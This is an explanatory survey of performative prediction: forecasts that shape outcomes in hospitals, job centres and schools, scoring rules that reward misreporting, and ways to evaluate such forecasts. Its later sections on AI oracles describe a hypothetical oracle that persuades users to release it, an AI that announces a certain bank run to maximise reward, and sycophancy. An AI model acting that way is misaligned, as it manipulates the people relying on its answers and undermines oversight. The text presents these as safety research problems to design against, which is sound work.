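In the pneumonia case, from a study in Pittsburgh, an algorithm predicts each patient's risk of dying so that doctors can decide whom to admit to hospital. It predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients because the hospital had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors admitted only patients with high predicted risk, they would send the asthma patients home, and more of them would die.

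The unemployment case is based on a recent scheme in Austria. An algorithm predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and caseworkers use the predictions to allocate a limited number of training places. Zezulka and Genin divide policymakers into hawks and doves. Hawks want to give the best courses to people at moderate risk because they think training is wasted on those at high risk, while doves want to give them to the people at highest risk. If policymakers follow the hawks, high-risk workers get no training and stay unemployed, so the prediction looks accurate.

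Zezulka and Genin consider the asthma error less dangerous in one respect, because the modellers would see from the deaths that something was wrong. The high-risk workers' continued unemployment would instead look like proof that nothing could have helped them.

### The forecast that comes true

One proposal is to publish the forecast that will be correct once people have reacted to it, but that forecast can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose 30% of the asthma patients die if the hospital sends them home and 5% die in intensive care. Doctors give more care as the forecast p rises, so that the risk is 0.30 − p for forecasts up to 0.25. The only correct forecast is then 15%. Doctors respond to it with too little care, and 150 of every 1,000 patients die, compared with 50 if all of them had received intensive care. Zezulka and Genin conclude that a forecaster who aims only to be correct accepts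 worse outcomes than the doctors could achieve.

A single forecast that stays accurate after people react to it is still useful. Nobody chooses how voters respond to an election poll the way a doctor chooses a treatment. A newspaper could hardly print a separate result for each possible response, and a reader who wants to know who will win needs one number that already allows for the response. Planners often need one too. A hospital ordering supplies for next winter has to know how many patients it will treat, and it can't get that number from a list of what would happen under each policy.

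People also need to trust forecasts to use them, and accuracy earns that trust. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* models people who face a collective risk and decide whether to believe a forecaster based on how accurate she has been, so they stop believing her if she is repeatedly wrong. Perdomo's result also shows that she can always be accurate on average. These arguments are strongest when no identifiable person is using the forecast to decide who gets help. They don't justify the 15% forecast, because the doctor reading it does have such a decision to make.

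### The forecast with the best consequences

Another proposal is steering, which means choosing a forecast for its effects. Its defenders can start from example C, where 0.2 and 0.7 are both correct and the forecaster has to choose between them. Publishing nothing would also have consequences. Ortmann argues that when a forecaster can't avoid such a choice, some way of making it must be justifiable.

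The best real example is probably Covid-19. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White and colleagues examine an Imperial College London model that may have influenced scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. They argue that a model can succeed by changing the course of an epidemic, even if its predictions then fail. Ortmann reports their comparison with a doctor who warns a patient that his way of life may kill him. Nobody thinks worse of the doctor if the patient takes up exercise and lives. Most of the public also shared the goal of keeping infections down, so the modellers weren't imposing an unusual one. Van Basshuysen's *Austinian model evaluation* (2023) defends the general claim that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose of a model.

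The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that it never is, because scientists would be making value judgements on behalf of a public that hadn't asked them to. Zezulka and Genin add a practical objection, that steering may stop working once people suspect it. Suppose the modellers want more women in training, and know that caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk. They label more women in Graz as moderate risks, and at first this works. Then the caseworkers notice the shift, suspect that the modellers are understating the risk, and start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

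Under a more cautious rule, scientists would use values only to decide which errors to avoid. Many philosophers accept that a scientist should take more care to avoid a mistake that could kill someone. But Zezulka and Genin point out that this rule gives no guidance on forecasts that make themselves true. The 15% forecast for asthma patients, for example, contains no error to avoid.

Van Basshuysen argues that the danger to democracy comes from one forecaster, or a group who all think alike, having more influence than the quality of their work deserves. Rival forecasts would reduce that influence. This helps in a public debate about a pandemic, but a caseworker usually sees only one score.

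The doctor's warning may be a better argument for conditional forecasts than for steering. In Ortmann's description, the doctor tells her patient that he will live longer if he lives more healthily. She hopes to change his behaviour, but she does it by telling him what she believes about each option, so she doesn't have to mislead him. She would be steering him in the objectionable sense if she exaggerated.

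### The same numbers for people who disagree

Zezulka and Genin trace the trouble in both cases to an ambiguity. "This patient is low risk" can mean that she is likely to do well whatever the doctor does, or only that she is likely to do well if the doctor proceeds as usual. A standard prediction has the second meaning. The asthma patients are low risk in that sense because their usual treatment is intensive care, but a doctor who assumes the first meaning sends them home. The forecaster can remove the ambiguity by giving the risk with treatment and the risk without it.

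A hypothetical job centre shows how this could change the argument between hawks and doves. It has 100 workers in each of three risk groups and 100 training places. It currently trains the moderate-risk group, as the hawks recommend.

| Risk group | Long-term unemployed under current practice | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 40% |
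| Low | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Under current practice, 140 of the 300 workers stay unemployed. If the centre trained the high-risk group instead, 130 would (60 + 50 + 20). The doves' policy is therefore better even by the hawks' standard, which settles their disagreement. The ordinary forecasts of 80%, 40% and 20% are perfectly accurate, but they don't include what would happen if the centre trained the high-risk group.

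Zezulka and Genin report a similar result from their earlier work on Swiss administrative records. High-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain most from them. Giving them priority would narrow the gap between men's and women's prospects of finding work without raising unemployment overall. They accept that this won't always happen. Sharma and Wilder, whom they cite, found in data from randomised trials that the people at highest risk often don't benefit most.

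The two forecasts are still useful when the conflict is real. If training reduced the high-risk group's rate only to 75%, the doves' policy would leave 145 people unemployed, five more than the hawks' policy. A dove could say that helping the worst-off justifies five more people being unemployed, and a hawk could disagree. They would at least agree on the size of the trade-off, and might settle on a compromise, such as splitting the places.

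A system that only recommends whom to train gives caseworkers too little information to debate the choice. Suppose one system lists the 100 workers who would gain most from training, and another lists the 100 who would do worst without it. Zezulka and Genin imagine two caseworkers arguing about a man named Wallace, who is on the second list but not the first. He may rank 101st or 250th by gain from training, and neither list shows which. Zezulka and Genin want predictions that let each person judge the options by her own values and by everyone else's.

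These forecasts still depend on value judgments. Someone has to decide to predict long-term unemployment, and to consider training rather than childcare or a wage subsidy. Liu, Barocas and colleagues note in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* that in most areas there are many possible interventions for each person. A table that shows only the outcomes with and without training excludes the other options before any discussion begins, though anyone can see which ones are missing and ask for them.

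### Estimating what didn't happen

These forecasts are only as good as the evidence about options that people rarely or never took. In the asthma case, suppose the hospital put 990 of 1,000 patients in intensive care and sent ten home, one of whom died. The estimated risk of death for a patient sent home is then 10%, but with only ten patients, the true risk could plausibly be anything from below 1% to above 40%. The ten were presumably also the mildest cases, so the estimate may be too low for other patients. If the hospital had sent no one home, the records would provide no estimate of this risk.

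Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that statistical methods have difficulty with interventions that nobody has tried. Climate scientists can forecast temperatures for emission levels that have never occurred because they have physical models of the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable model of job training.

Even when both options appear in the records, comparing their outcomes may mislead. Suppose 500 of 1,000 unemployed workers are highly motivated. Of these, 40% stay unemployed without training and 30% with it. For the other 500, the figures are 80% and 70%. Training therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups. But caseworkers sent 400 of the motivated workers to training and only 100 of the others. In the records, 38% of the trained workers stayed unemployed, compared with 72% of the untrained, so training seems to lower the risk by 34 points. If the records don't include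 motivation, no statistical adjustment will recover the true figure, and hawks and doves would both rely on the same wrong estimate.

Zezulka and Genin answer that modern methods can estimate treatment effects for individuals, assuming the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They say that forecasters must justify this assumption case by case. Boeken and colleagues make the same assumption in their theory, and their extension to individual features allows for shared causes of the decision and the outcome only if the forecaster observes them. The finding about Swiss workers also depends on this assumption.

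Algorithms can make the problem worse. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a prediction is usually a fixed function of a person's features, so people with the same features get the same prediction. It can then be impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. A good conditional forecast may cause a similar problem, because once every doctor follows it, the hospital gets no new evidence about the other option.

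Randomised trials solve most of this where they are possible. Zezulka and Genin suggest using Kim and Perdomo's performative omnipredictors, which need such trials. Omnipredictors suit a debate about policy because they give nearly correct averages for each rule on an agreed list. They are less suited to the caseworkers' argument about Wallace because their estimates for particular kinds of people can be far off, as they were in the tutoring example.

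### Complacent doctors and alarmed patients

A conditional forecast may also change what happens under a given option, which is the case Boeken and colleagues warn about with their theorem. They concede that assuming this doesn't happen may be hard to justify. Zezulka and Genin give two examples. Doctors who read that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and treat her less carefully after admitting her. A patient who overhears his forecast may be so alarmed that he responds less well to treatment.

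Sharing a forecast for each option can change the outcomes, and the damage depends on whether the change differs between the options. Suppose a worker is told that his chance of staying unemployed is 80% without training and 60% with it, and this discourages him. If his chances rise to 85% and 65%, both forecasts are wrong, but training still lowers his risk by 20 points, so the caseworker will make the same decision. If discouragement also makes him learn less on the course, so that his chances become 85% and 80%, training lowers his risk by only 5 points, and sharing the forecasts has removed most of the benefit they described.

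Zezulka and Genin assume that such effects are small when the person who decides is not the one who provides the help, and when forecasters either share the forecasts only with the decision-maker or communicate them sensitively. They consider this usually realistic. It seems reasonable for a job centre that sends people to courses elsewhere. It is less obvious in a small hospital, where the doctor who admits a patient may also treat her, or in a school where the teacher who sees the forecast also teaches the class.

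Keeping the forecasts private is also hard to reconcile with Zezulka and Genin's aim of giving everyone in a dispute the same numbers. A job centre could publish the average results for each group and show individual forecasts only to caseworkers. Hawks and doves could then argue about policy in public, but Wallace couldn't challenge the two numbers used to decide whether he gets a place, because he wouldn't see them.

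## Rewarding forecasters for accuracy when they can influence the outcome

A forecast for each option helps a decision-maker only if the forecaster reports what she believes. The usual way to encourage this is to pay her by a proper scoring rule, so that honest reporting maximizes her expected payment when the forecast can't affect the event. But if someone acts on her forecasts, she can influence which of them will ever be checked and how hard the event will be to predict.

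### How a misreport can earn more

Boeken and colleagues work through a case adapted from Othman and Sandholm's research on forecasts for decision-makers. In the job centre version, Wallace has a 50% chance of finding work after course X and a 25% chance after course Y. The centre asks for a forecast for each course, sends him on the course with the higher forecast, and scores the forecaster only on that course. Her score is minus the squared error.

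| Forecast for X | Forecast for Y | Course taken | Wallace's chance of work | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | X | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | Y | 25% | −0.19 |

The forecaster earns less for an honest report because an event with a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. By understating Wallace's chance of work after X, she gets the centre to choose Y, whose result she can predict better. This halves his chance of work, and nobody can detect it from the records, because her forecast for Y is correct and he never takes X.

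Boeken and colleagues describe the same incentive in traffic forecasting. A forecaster who finds jams on one road hard to predict can gain by falsely announcing a terrible jam there, so that drivers take a road she finds easier to predict.

The forecaster may also gain by misreporting her forecast for the option that the decision-maker takes. Suppose 90% of patients survive with an operation and 50% without it, but an insurer pays for the operation only if the forecast of survival with it is at least 95%. If the forecaster reports 90%, the patient has no operation and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If she reports 95%, the operation goes ahead and her expected score is −0.0925, although her forecast is five percentage points too high. She gains because the result of the operation is easier to predict, and it is a coincidence that the false report also saves lives.

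Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. It covers any rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of a fairly predictable event earns more, on average, than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. Squared error and the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, are both such rules. If, as far as the payer knows, the decision could depend on the forecasts in any way at all, then in some cases the best-paid report is wrong about an option that the decision-maker takes. This is true even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. The theorem doesn't apply to a flat fee, which gives the forecaster no reason to lie but also no reason to make an effort.

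### A single public forecast

A conditional forecast isn't always practical, so it matters how the same rewards affect a forecaster who publishes one number. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who knows the reaction function and maximises her expected score. In the paper, she counts as honest if her forecast is a fixed point, because she then believes the number even after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

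They prove that a forecaster who maximises her score will almost never be honest in this sense. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if someone draws the reaction function at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability is zero that the best-paid forecast is a fixed point somewhere between 0 and 1. (A rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast has no influence, honesty earns strictly more than any other report.)

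The size of the error follows from a condition that Oesterheld and colleagues derive for every scoring rule. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, it says that at the best-paid forecast p, unless p is 0 or 1,

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½),

where g′ is the slope of the reaction function. So the error is the slope times the distance of the forecast from 50%, and it can't exceed half the slope. That limit is large even for moderate influence. Suppose a charity appeal reaches its target with probability 0.4 + 0.4p, because donors prefer appeals that they expect to succeed. The only correct forecast is 67%, which has an expected squared error of 0.222. If the forecaster publishes 100% instead, the appeal succeeds 80% of the time, and her expected squared error falls to 0.2, the lowest possible. She is then wrong by 20 percentage points, exactly half the slope.

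To see how large the errors would be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible results, and 948 of the calculations finished in time. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the five published probabilities and the five actual probabilities after publication. This error averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Nothing suggests that real reactions resemble these random ones, so the figures show only that substantial errors can occur without a contrived example.

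### A newspaper that predicts a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a bank-run example that shows how badly the incentive can work when there are several fixed points. Readers of a newspaper decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing its AI's forecast, and the reaction function is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The paper gives the function and its fixed points, which are 10%, 60% and 90%. The squared errors follow by arithmetic.

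| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among the correct forecasts, a 10% and a 90% chance of a run have the same expected squared error. A newspaper that rewarded the AI for accuracy would therefore give it the same expected reward for either forecast, even though the bank would probably survive after the first and probably fail after the second. If the AI can also publish incorrect forecasts, it maximizes its expected reward by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain.

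For yes-or-no events, a payer who knows the greatest possible slope of g can design a rule that makes the best-paid forecast as close to honest as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential function that makes the expected loss of payment from a small misreport rise steeply with the forecast. If the slope is at most 0.4 and she wants the error to stay below one percentage point, a misreport near 75% has to reduce the expected payment by about 22,000 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. A forecaster would then have little reason to take care over forecasts near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary to a similar extreme under every rule with this kind of guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error a payer can guarantee grows in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

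Even the exponential rule pays more for a correct forecast at a higher fixed point. In the bank example, it pays more for 90% than for 10%. The mirror image of the rule pays more for 10%, so the payer could choose the version that favours the better outcome, provided she knows beforehand which outcome is better and how the depositors will react.

### Paying for good decisions

A decision-maker could instead pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the job centre pays one unit when Wallace finds work, the forecaster expects 0.5 if he takes course X and 0.25 if he takes course Y, so she will give whatever forecast gets him sent on X. Boeken and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) with showing that, under this reward, honest reporting earns her at least as much as any other strategy if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

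But it is only one of them, because she could report 90% for X and 10% for Y and earn the same. Theorem 4 in Boeken and colleagues' paper fixes this by adding a small proper score for the option the decision-maker takes. In Wallace's case the better course is ahead by 0.25, so the added score could be 0.2 × (1 − the squared error).

| Forecasts for X and Y | Course taken | Pay for the result | Added score | Total |
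|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | X | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 90%, 10% | X | 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.618 |
| 20%, 25% | Y | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.413 |

The payment for the result makes the forecaster recommend the right course, and the added score makes her report that course's true chance of success. She still has no reason to be honest about the other course, as long as her forecast for it doesn't change the decision. Boeken and colleagues show that no scoring rule can fully solve this problem if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

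The method also requires the payer to know, before hearing any forecasts, a minimum gap in value between the options, and to keep the added score smaller than that gap. Suppose a third course, Z, gives Wallace a 95% chance of work but costs as much as 0.47 successes are worth. Its net value is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 for X. If the added score is still worth up to 0.2, the forecaster earns 0.650 when he takes X and 0.671 when he takes Z, so she will understate his chance of work with X. Boeken and colleagues suggest that assuming a minimum gap is reasonable for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. It seems less reasonable when the decision-maker needs a forecast because the options look similar.

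Another drawback is that the forecaster now gains whenever the decision-maker's goal is met, however that happens. This hardly matters if she can influence the outcome only through the pair of numbers she reports. It matters more for a capable AI, because rewarding it for good results gives it a goal in the world, which some AI designs aim to avoid.

### Paying only for the forecaster's own error

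The forecaster steers Wallace towards course Y to reduce q(1 − q), the part of her expected squared error that comes from the randomness of the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring her only on the other part, (p − q)², which they call the performative divergence. This is zero whenever her forecast equals the probability it brings about, however uncertain the outcome is.

The payer doesn't know q, but can estimate the error from repeated cases. If n people take a course and a fraction r of them find work, the estimate for a forecast p is

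(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance, which would make r differ slightly from p even if p were exactly right. For example, if the forecast is 50% and 40 of 100 people find work, the estimated error is 0.01 − 0.0024, or 0.0076. The estimate can be noisy, but it is right on average for any n of at least two, so a forecaster who cares about her average pay does best with a correct forecast.

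In the job centre, the honest report and the misreport that sends everyone like Wallace to Y now both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying about X, but doesn't lose either. To give her a reason to be honest about both courses, the centre has to send some people on each.

Chen and colleagues proposed a related method in 2011. The centre chooses a course at random, with known probabilities, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the course it chose. If it picks the better-looking course nine times out of ten, it scores the forecast for the other course one time in ten and multiplies that score by ten. Each forecast then has the same weight on average whichever course the centre prefers, and understating X lowers the forecaster's score by an average of 0.09 per person. But of every 1,000 people like Wallace, 25 fewer find work than if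 the centre always chose X.

Penalizing only error works for single public forecasts too, if at least one correct forecast exists. The forecaster in example A would publish 3/7, the fixed point, instead of 0.444. The newspaper's AI would no longer announce that a bank run is certain, but it would have no reason to prefer publishing 10% to publishing 90%. The method also can't score a forecast of an event that happens only once, because one outcome isn't enough to estimate the randomness.

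### Paying forecasters relative to each other

A second forecaster can replace that estimate. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson has two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where each earns her own score minus the others'. An event that is easier to predict raises every forecaster's score by the same amount, so none gains by steering towards it.

Suppose the job centre asks two forecasters who both know the true chances, and uses the average of their forecasts. If both are honest, Wallace takes X, and each has an expected score of −0.25, so the difference between their expected scores is zero. If one of them reports 20% for X, the average for X is 35%, which is still above 25%, so he still takes X. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is −0.34 and her rival's is −0.25, so she expects to lose 0.09. If both report 20%, Wallace takes Y and the difference is zero, but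 either of them could expect to gain 0.09 by reporting honestly instead.

Hudson proves that when forecasters are in zero-sum competition, the decision-maker can elicit honest forecasts and always take the best action, without choosing at random. A second theorem shows that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. The decision-maker can also search a large set of possible actions efficiently.

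The same subtraction works for a single public forecast. Suppose the newspaper publishes one forecaster's number p and keeps the other's secret until the outcome is known. If the second forecaster sees p and knows the reaction function g, her best report is g(p). The first forecaster's score minus hers is then −(p − g(p))² on average. This is the penalty that Boeken and colleagues want to impose, but it doesn't require repeated cases.

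This depends on the second forecaster knowing as much as the first. Suppose the second knows nothing about the courses and always says 50%. The first gains nothing on average if Wallace takes X, because 50% is the right forecast for X, but she gains 0.0625 if he takes Y. She can get him to take Y by reporting 20% for X and 25% for Y, which makes the averages 35% and 37.5%. A payer could try to avoid this by using two copies of the same AI, but each copy would have to ignore that the other will probably make the same choice.

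Hudson tested the method on models in a toy environment that rewarded steering. Models trained on the zero-sum reward didn't learn to steer. In models that had already learned to steer, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more completely than taking away the reward for steering did.

### Scoring an AI on answers that nobody reads

AI safety researchers have worried about these incentives since before the machine-learning literature on performative prediction began. Their concern is that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could influence the world through its answers if it were capable enough, for example by persuading its users to give it more control. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and look for rewards that give the oracle no reason to choose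 such an answer.

A counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random fraction of occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward before anyone sees the answer. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

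Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 with no prediction published, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because it never learnt from them. The self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

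Whether this is a fault depends on the use. In example A, if a student without a forecast gets no help, the oracle would give a 60% chance of dropping out, which a school wants to know when deciding whom to help. That number is wrong for the students who then get help, but a warning is meant to change the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, where users want to use the predictions to prevent what they describe.

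The design requires automatic scoring that nobody can manipulate and questions precise enough for a machine to mark. When the system hides an answer, the outcome must still be the one that users care about. If they ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or the oracle learns nothing useful. Users also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle when the answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting what happens after they read the second one's answer.

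### Who chooses between fixed points

None of these rewards fully settles which forecast appears when several would come true. The choice can matter more than the forecaster's accuracy, since in the bank example it decides whether the chance of a run is 10% or 90%. Each method leaves it to something different:

- Squared error favours the fixed point furthest from 50%, and the exponential rule favours the highest.
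- Charging only for error, or paying forecasters relative to each other, leaves the forecaster indifferent, so any slight preference of her own can decide.
- Retraining settles on whichever fixed point its starting forecast leads to.

In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine the last kind of method for AI. A stop gradient makes the training algorithm treat the outcome as given, ignoring the forecast's effect on it. Oesterheld and colleagues think a model trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose between fixed points to serve any goal. They reach a similar result for prediction markets, where the price ends up near a fixed point if each trader is too small to move it much.

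An accidental choice can still be bad. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a model only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. One person replying in the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* also accepts that having one fixed point is probably safer. But a user has to know a good deal about the reaction function to tell whether it has only one.

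Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can pick only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe, such as the names of companies whose shares might do best. People do read these answers, so the oracle can still influence the result. The worst questions to ask are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, because the oracle would then be deciding the result.

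### Reporting a range that a rule determines

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) accepts that an oracle will influence people, since they consult it to act on its answers. He objects to the counterfactual oracle because its answers are conditional on nobody reading them, and anyone who has read one knows that this condition is false. He aims to remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent answers by having it report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

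The oracle's set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if a reader adopted any part of the set and acted on that part. Adopting no part counts as having no forecast, so the set always includes the probability without a forecast. Many sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, even if the reaction function is discontinuous. In a simpler version, the oracle reports only intervals.

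In Example C, suppose that the doctors treat half the patients when they have no forecast, so that 45% survive, and that they judge an interval by its midpoint.

1. The oracle starts from the probability without a forecast, 45%.
2. If it published 45%, the doctors would treat nobody, and 20% would survive. The interval must therefore stretch from 20% to 45%.
3. Every interval inside that one has a midpoint below 50% and also leads to 20%. Nothing new appears, so the oracle reports "20% to 45%".

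The doctors then treat nobody, and 20% of the patients survive. If they had treated 70% of patients without a forecast, 55% would have survived, the oracle would have reported 55% to 70%, and the doctors would have treated everyone. Removing the oracle's discretion doesn't remove the harm, because the patients' survival still depends on what the doctors happened to do before.

Heitzig also describes an even-handed version, which must include every single-number forecast that would come true. For example C it reports 20% to 70%. The midpoint is below 50%, so doctors who went by it would still withhold the treatment. But a doctor who saw such a wide range might ask what the difference depended on, and she could learn that from a conditional forecast. In example B, where no single number is right, the oracle would report 20% to 70% if students without a forecast got no tutoring, which is true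 but not much help to a student.

For intervals, Heitzig proves a general result like the one in example C. The interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. The result requires a reaction function that is continuous and never falls, and readers whose response to a range is never more extreme than their responses to the numbers in it. His main example breaks the last condition. A founder asks about her startup's chance of success, which is 40% without a forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if she heard them. Because wide ranges unsettle her, the smallest set, if it needn't be an interval, is a block from 10% to about 26% with scattered points up to 40%, which excludes both 80% and 90%.

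To find its answer, the oracle has to predict how people would react to every range it might publish, but outcomes can be observed only for the range it publishes. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn to make these predictions.

### Whether an AI should look for self-consistent forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues value fixed points because users can safely base decisions on a forecast that matches the probability resulting from it. But they also say that a very capable oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all. An AI that searches for fixed points has to model how each possible forecast would influence its readers, and manipulating those readers would require the same model.

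*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make the world more predictable, which can be very dangerous even if its forecasts never settle on a fixed point. Ordinary retraining, by contrast, can reach a fixed point without any search for one, because developers fit each model to data that people produced while using the previous one. A model that gets there by accident has not learnt to prefer one outcome to another, but its users get the same forecast as they would if it had.

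*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the two tasks. Its predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. The predictor can still estimate what would happen if the system published a given number, which amounts to estimating g. A separate program, the scaffold, selects the number to publish. It searches for a number that the predictor would still give as its forecast if that number were published. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the number that comes closest.

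With the right criteria, this system would publish 70% in example C and 10% in the bank example. It would be steering the outcomes openly, and the people who write the criteria would be responsible for that. Heitzig proposes using his rule instead of those criteria at this step. In example C, the criterion of least harm is clearly better than his rule, because everyone wants the patients to live. His rule has more appeal where people disagree about which outcome is good, because it doesn't require anyone to decide.

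The evidence for all of these proposals is thin. Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but it depends on assumptions about how rare such predictors are, and they haven't built the system. The experiments by Armstrong and O'Rourke and by Hudson used small models in invented settings, and the simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the highest-reward forecasts directly, without training an AI. None of these studies showed an AI's forecasts to people who could act on them.

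The closest evidence Bengio and colleagues cite from current systems is sycophancy, in which language models tell users what they want to hear. They argue that training on human approval makes this kind of problem worse because it rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them. Sycophancy supports the general worry about rewarding models for the effects of their answers, but it doesn't show that current models choose a forecast because it will come true.

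## Checking a calibration guarantee after the forecasts are in use

A hospital like the one in example C, where a survival forecast of 20% comes true, can't tell from its own records whether the forecast caused the deaths. To find out, it needs to know what happens to similar patients when the doctors don't see the forecast.

### Hiding some of the forecasts

The simplest design is to compute the forecast for every patient and show it to the doctors for a random half of them. The two halves are then alike, apart from chance, so any difference in survival comes from showing the forecast. If the forecast is 20%, the results might look like this:

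| Survival, forecast hidden | Survival, forecast shown | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Showing the forecast made no difference |
| 45% | 20% | The forecast came true because the doctors saw it |
| 20% | 45% | The forecast was right until the doctors acted on it |

If we checked only the half where the forecast was shown, it would pass in the first two rows and fail in the third, where it saved lives. The half where it was hidden is also a fair test of whether the forecast describes usual care. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle uses the same method, learning only from answers that nobody reads.

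This trial is easier to defend than one that shows people random predictions, because patients in the hidden half get the care they would have had anyway. The shown half gives the value of the reaction function g at the published forecast, and the hidden half gives the chance of survival with no forecast. But the trial reveals less than one with random predictions, because neither half shows what a different forecast, such as 70%, would have done.

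After a trial ends, an organisation can keep hiding the forecasts for a small random share of cases, called a hold-out group. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 forecasts a year and hides 500. If 20% of the hidden patients have the event, the hospital can estimate the rate without forecasts to within about 3.5 percentage points, and it can update this estimate every year as treatments and patients change. The hold-out group also provides retraining data that the forecasts haven't influenced. However, 500 people a year miss any benefit from the forecasts, so a hold-out may be hard to justify if the hospital is already confident that the forecasts help.

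### Randomising whole schools

Hiding half of the forecasts to measure their effect doesn't work if showing the other half changes outcomes in the hidden group. Suppose a school has 100 students like those in example B, who drop out with probability 0.7 without tutoring and 0.2 with it, and has tutors for 20 of them. The school shows its teachers the forecasts for a random half of the students, and the teachers give all 20 places to students in that half, the ones they were warned about. On average, 50% of the shown group and 70% of the hidden group drop out, so the forecasts appear to lower the dropout rate by 20 points. But the school would average 60 dropouts however it shared out the 20 places.

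A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by giving the forecasts to all the students in some schools and none in others. But students in the same school tend to have similar results, so each extra student adds less information. The intracluster correlation, r, is the share of the variation in results that lies between schools. With m students per school, the effective sample size is the number of students divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 38,000 students in 73 schools and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is about 27, so the trial is about as informative as one with 1,400 independent students. It could easily miss a change of 3 percentage points in a 10% dropout rate, although adjusting for students' earlier results would help.

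*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early-warning system in 2014. After a year, chronic absenteeism was slightly lower in those schools, but the paper reports no effect on the trial's other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. However, *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), a general survey, says the same trial also reduced course failure.

 

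*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* and the Wisconsin study differ on grades but not on attendance. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions to the first.

Both trials tested the whole package of software, training and staff time, and both ended too early to measure graduation. Many schools in the larger trial struggled to put the system into use.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

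Organisations rarely run a trial before they adopt a forecasting system, so they often compare results from before and after adoption. Suppose the dropout rate among high-risk students falls from 30% to 25% in the three years after a state introduces forecasts. The forecasts may have caused the fall, but so may a better job market, a new attendance law or an easier exam. A comparison with schools without the system would help to separate these explanations, provided that dropout rates in both groups were following the same trend beforehand.

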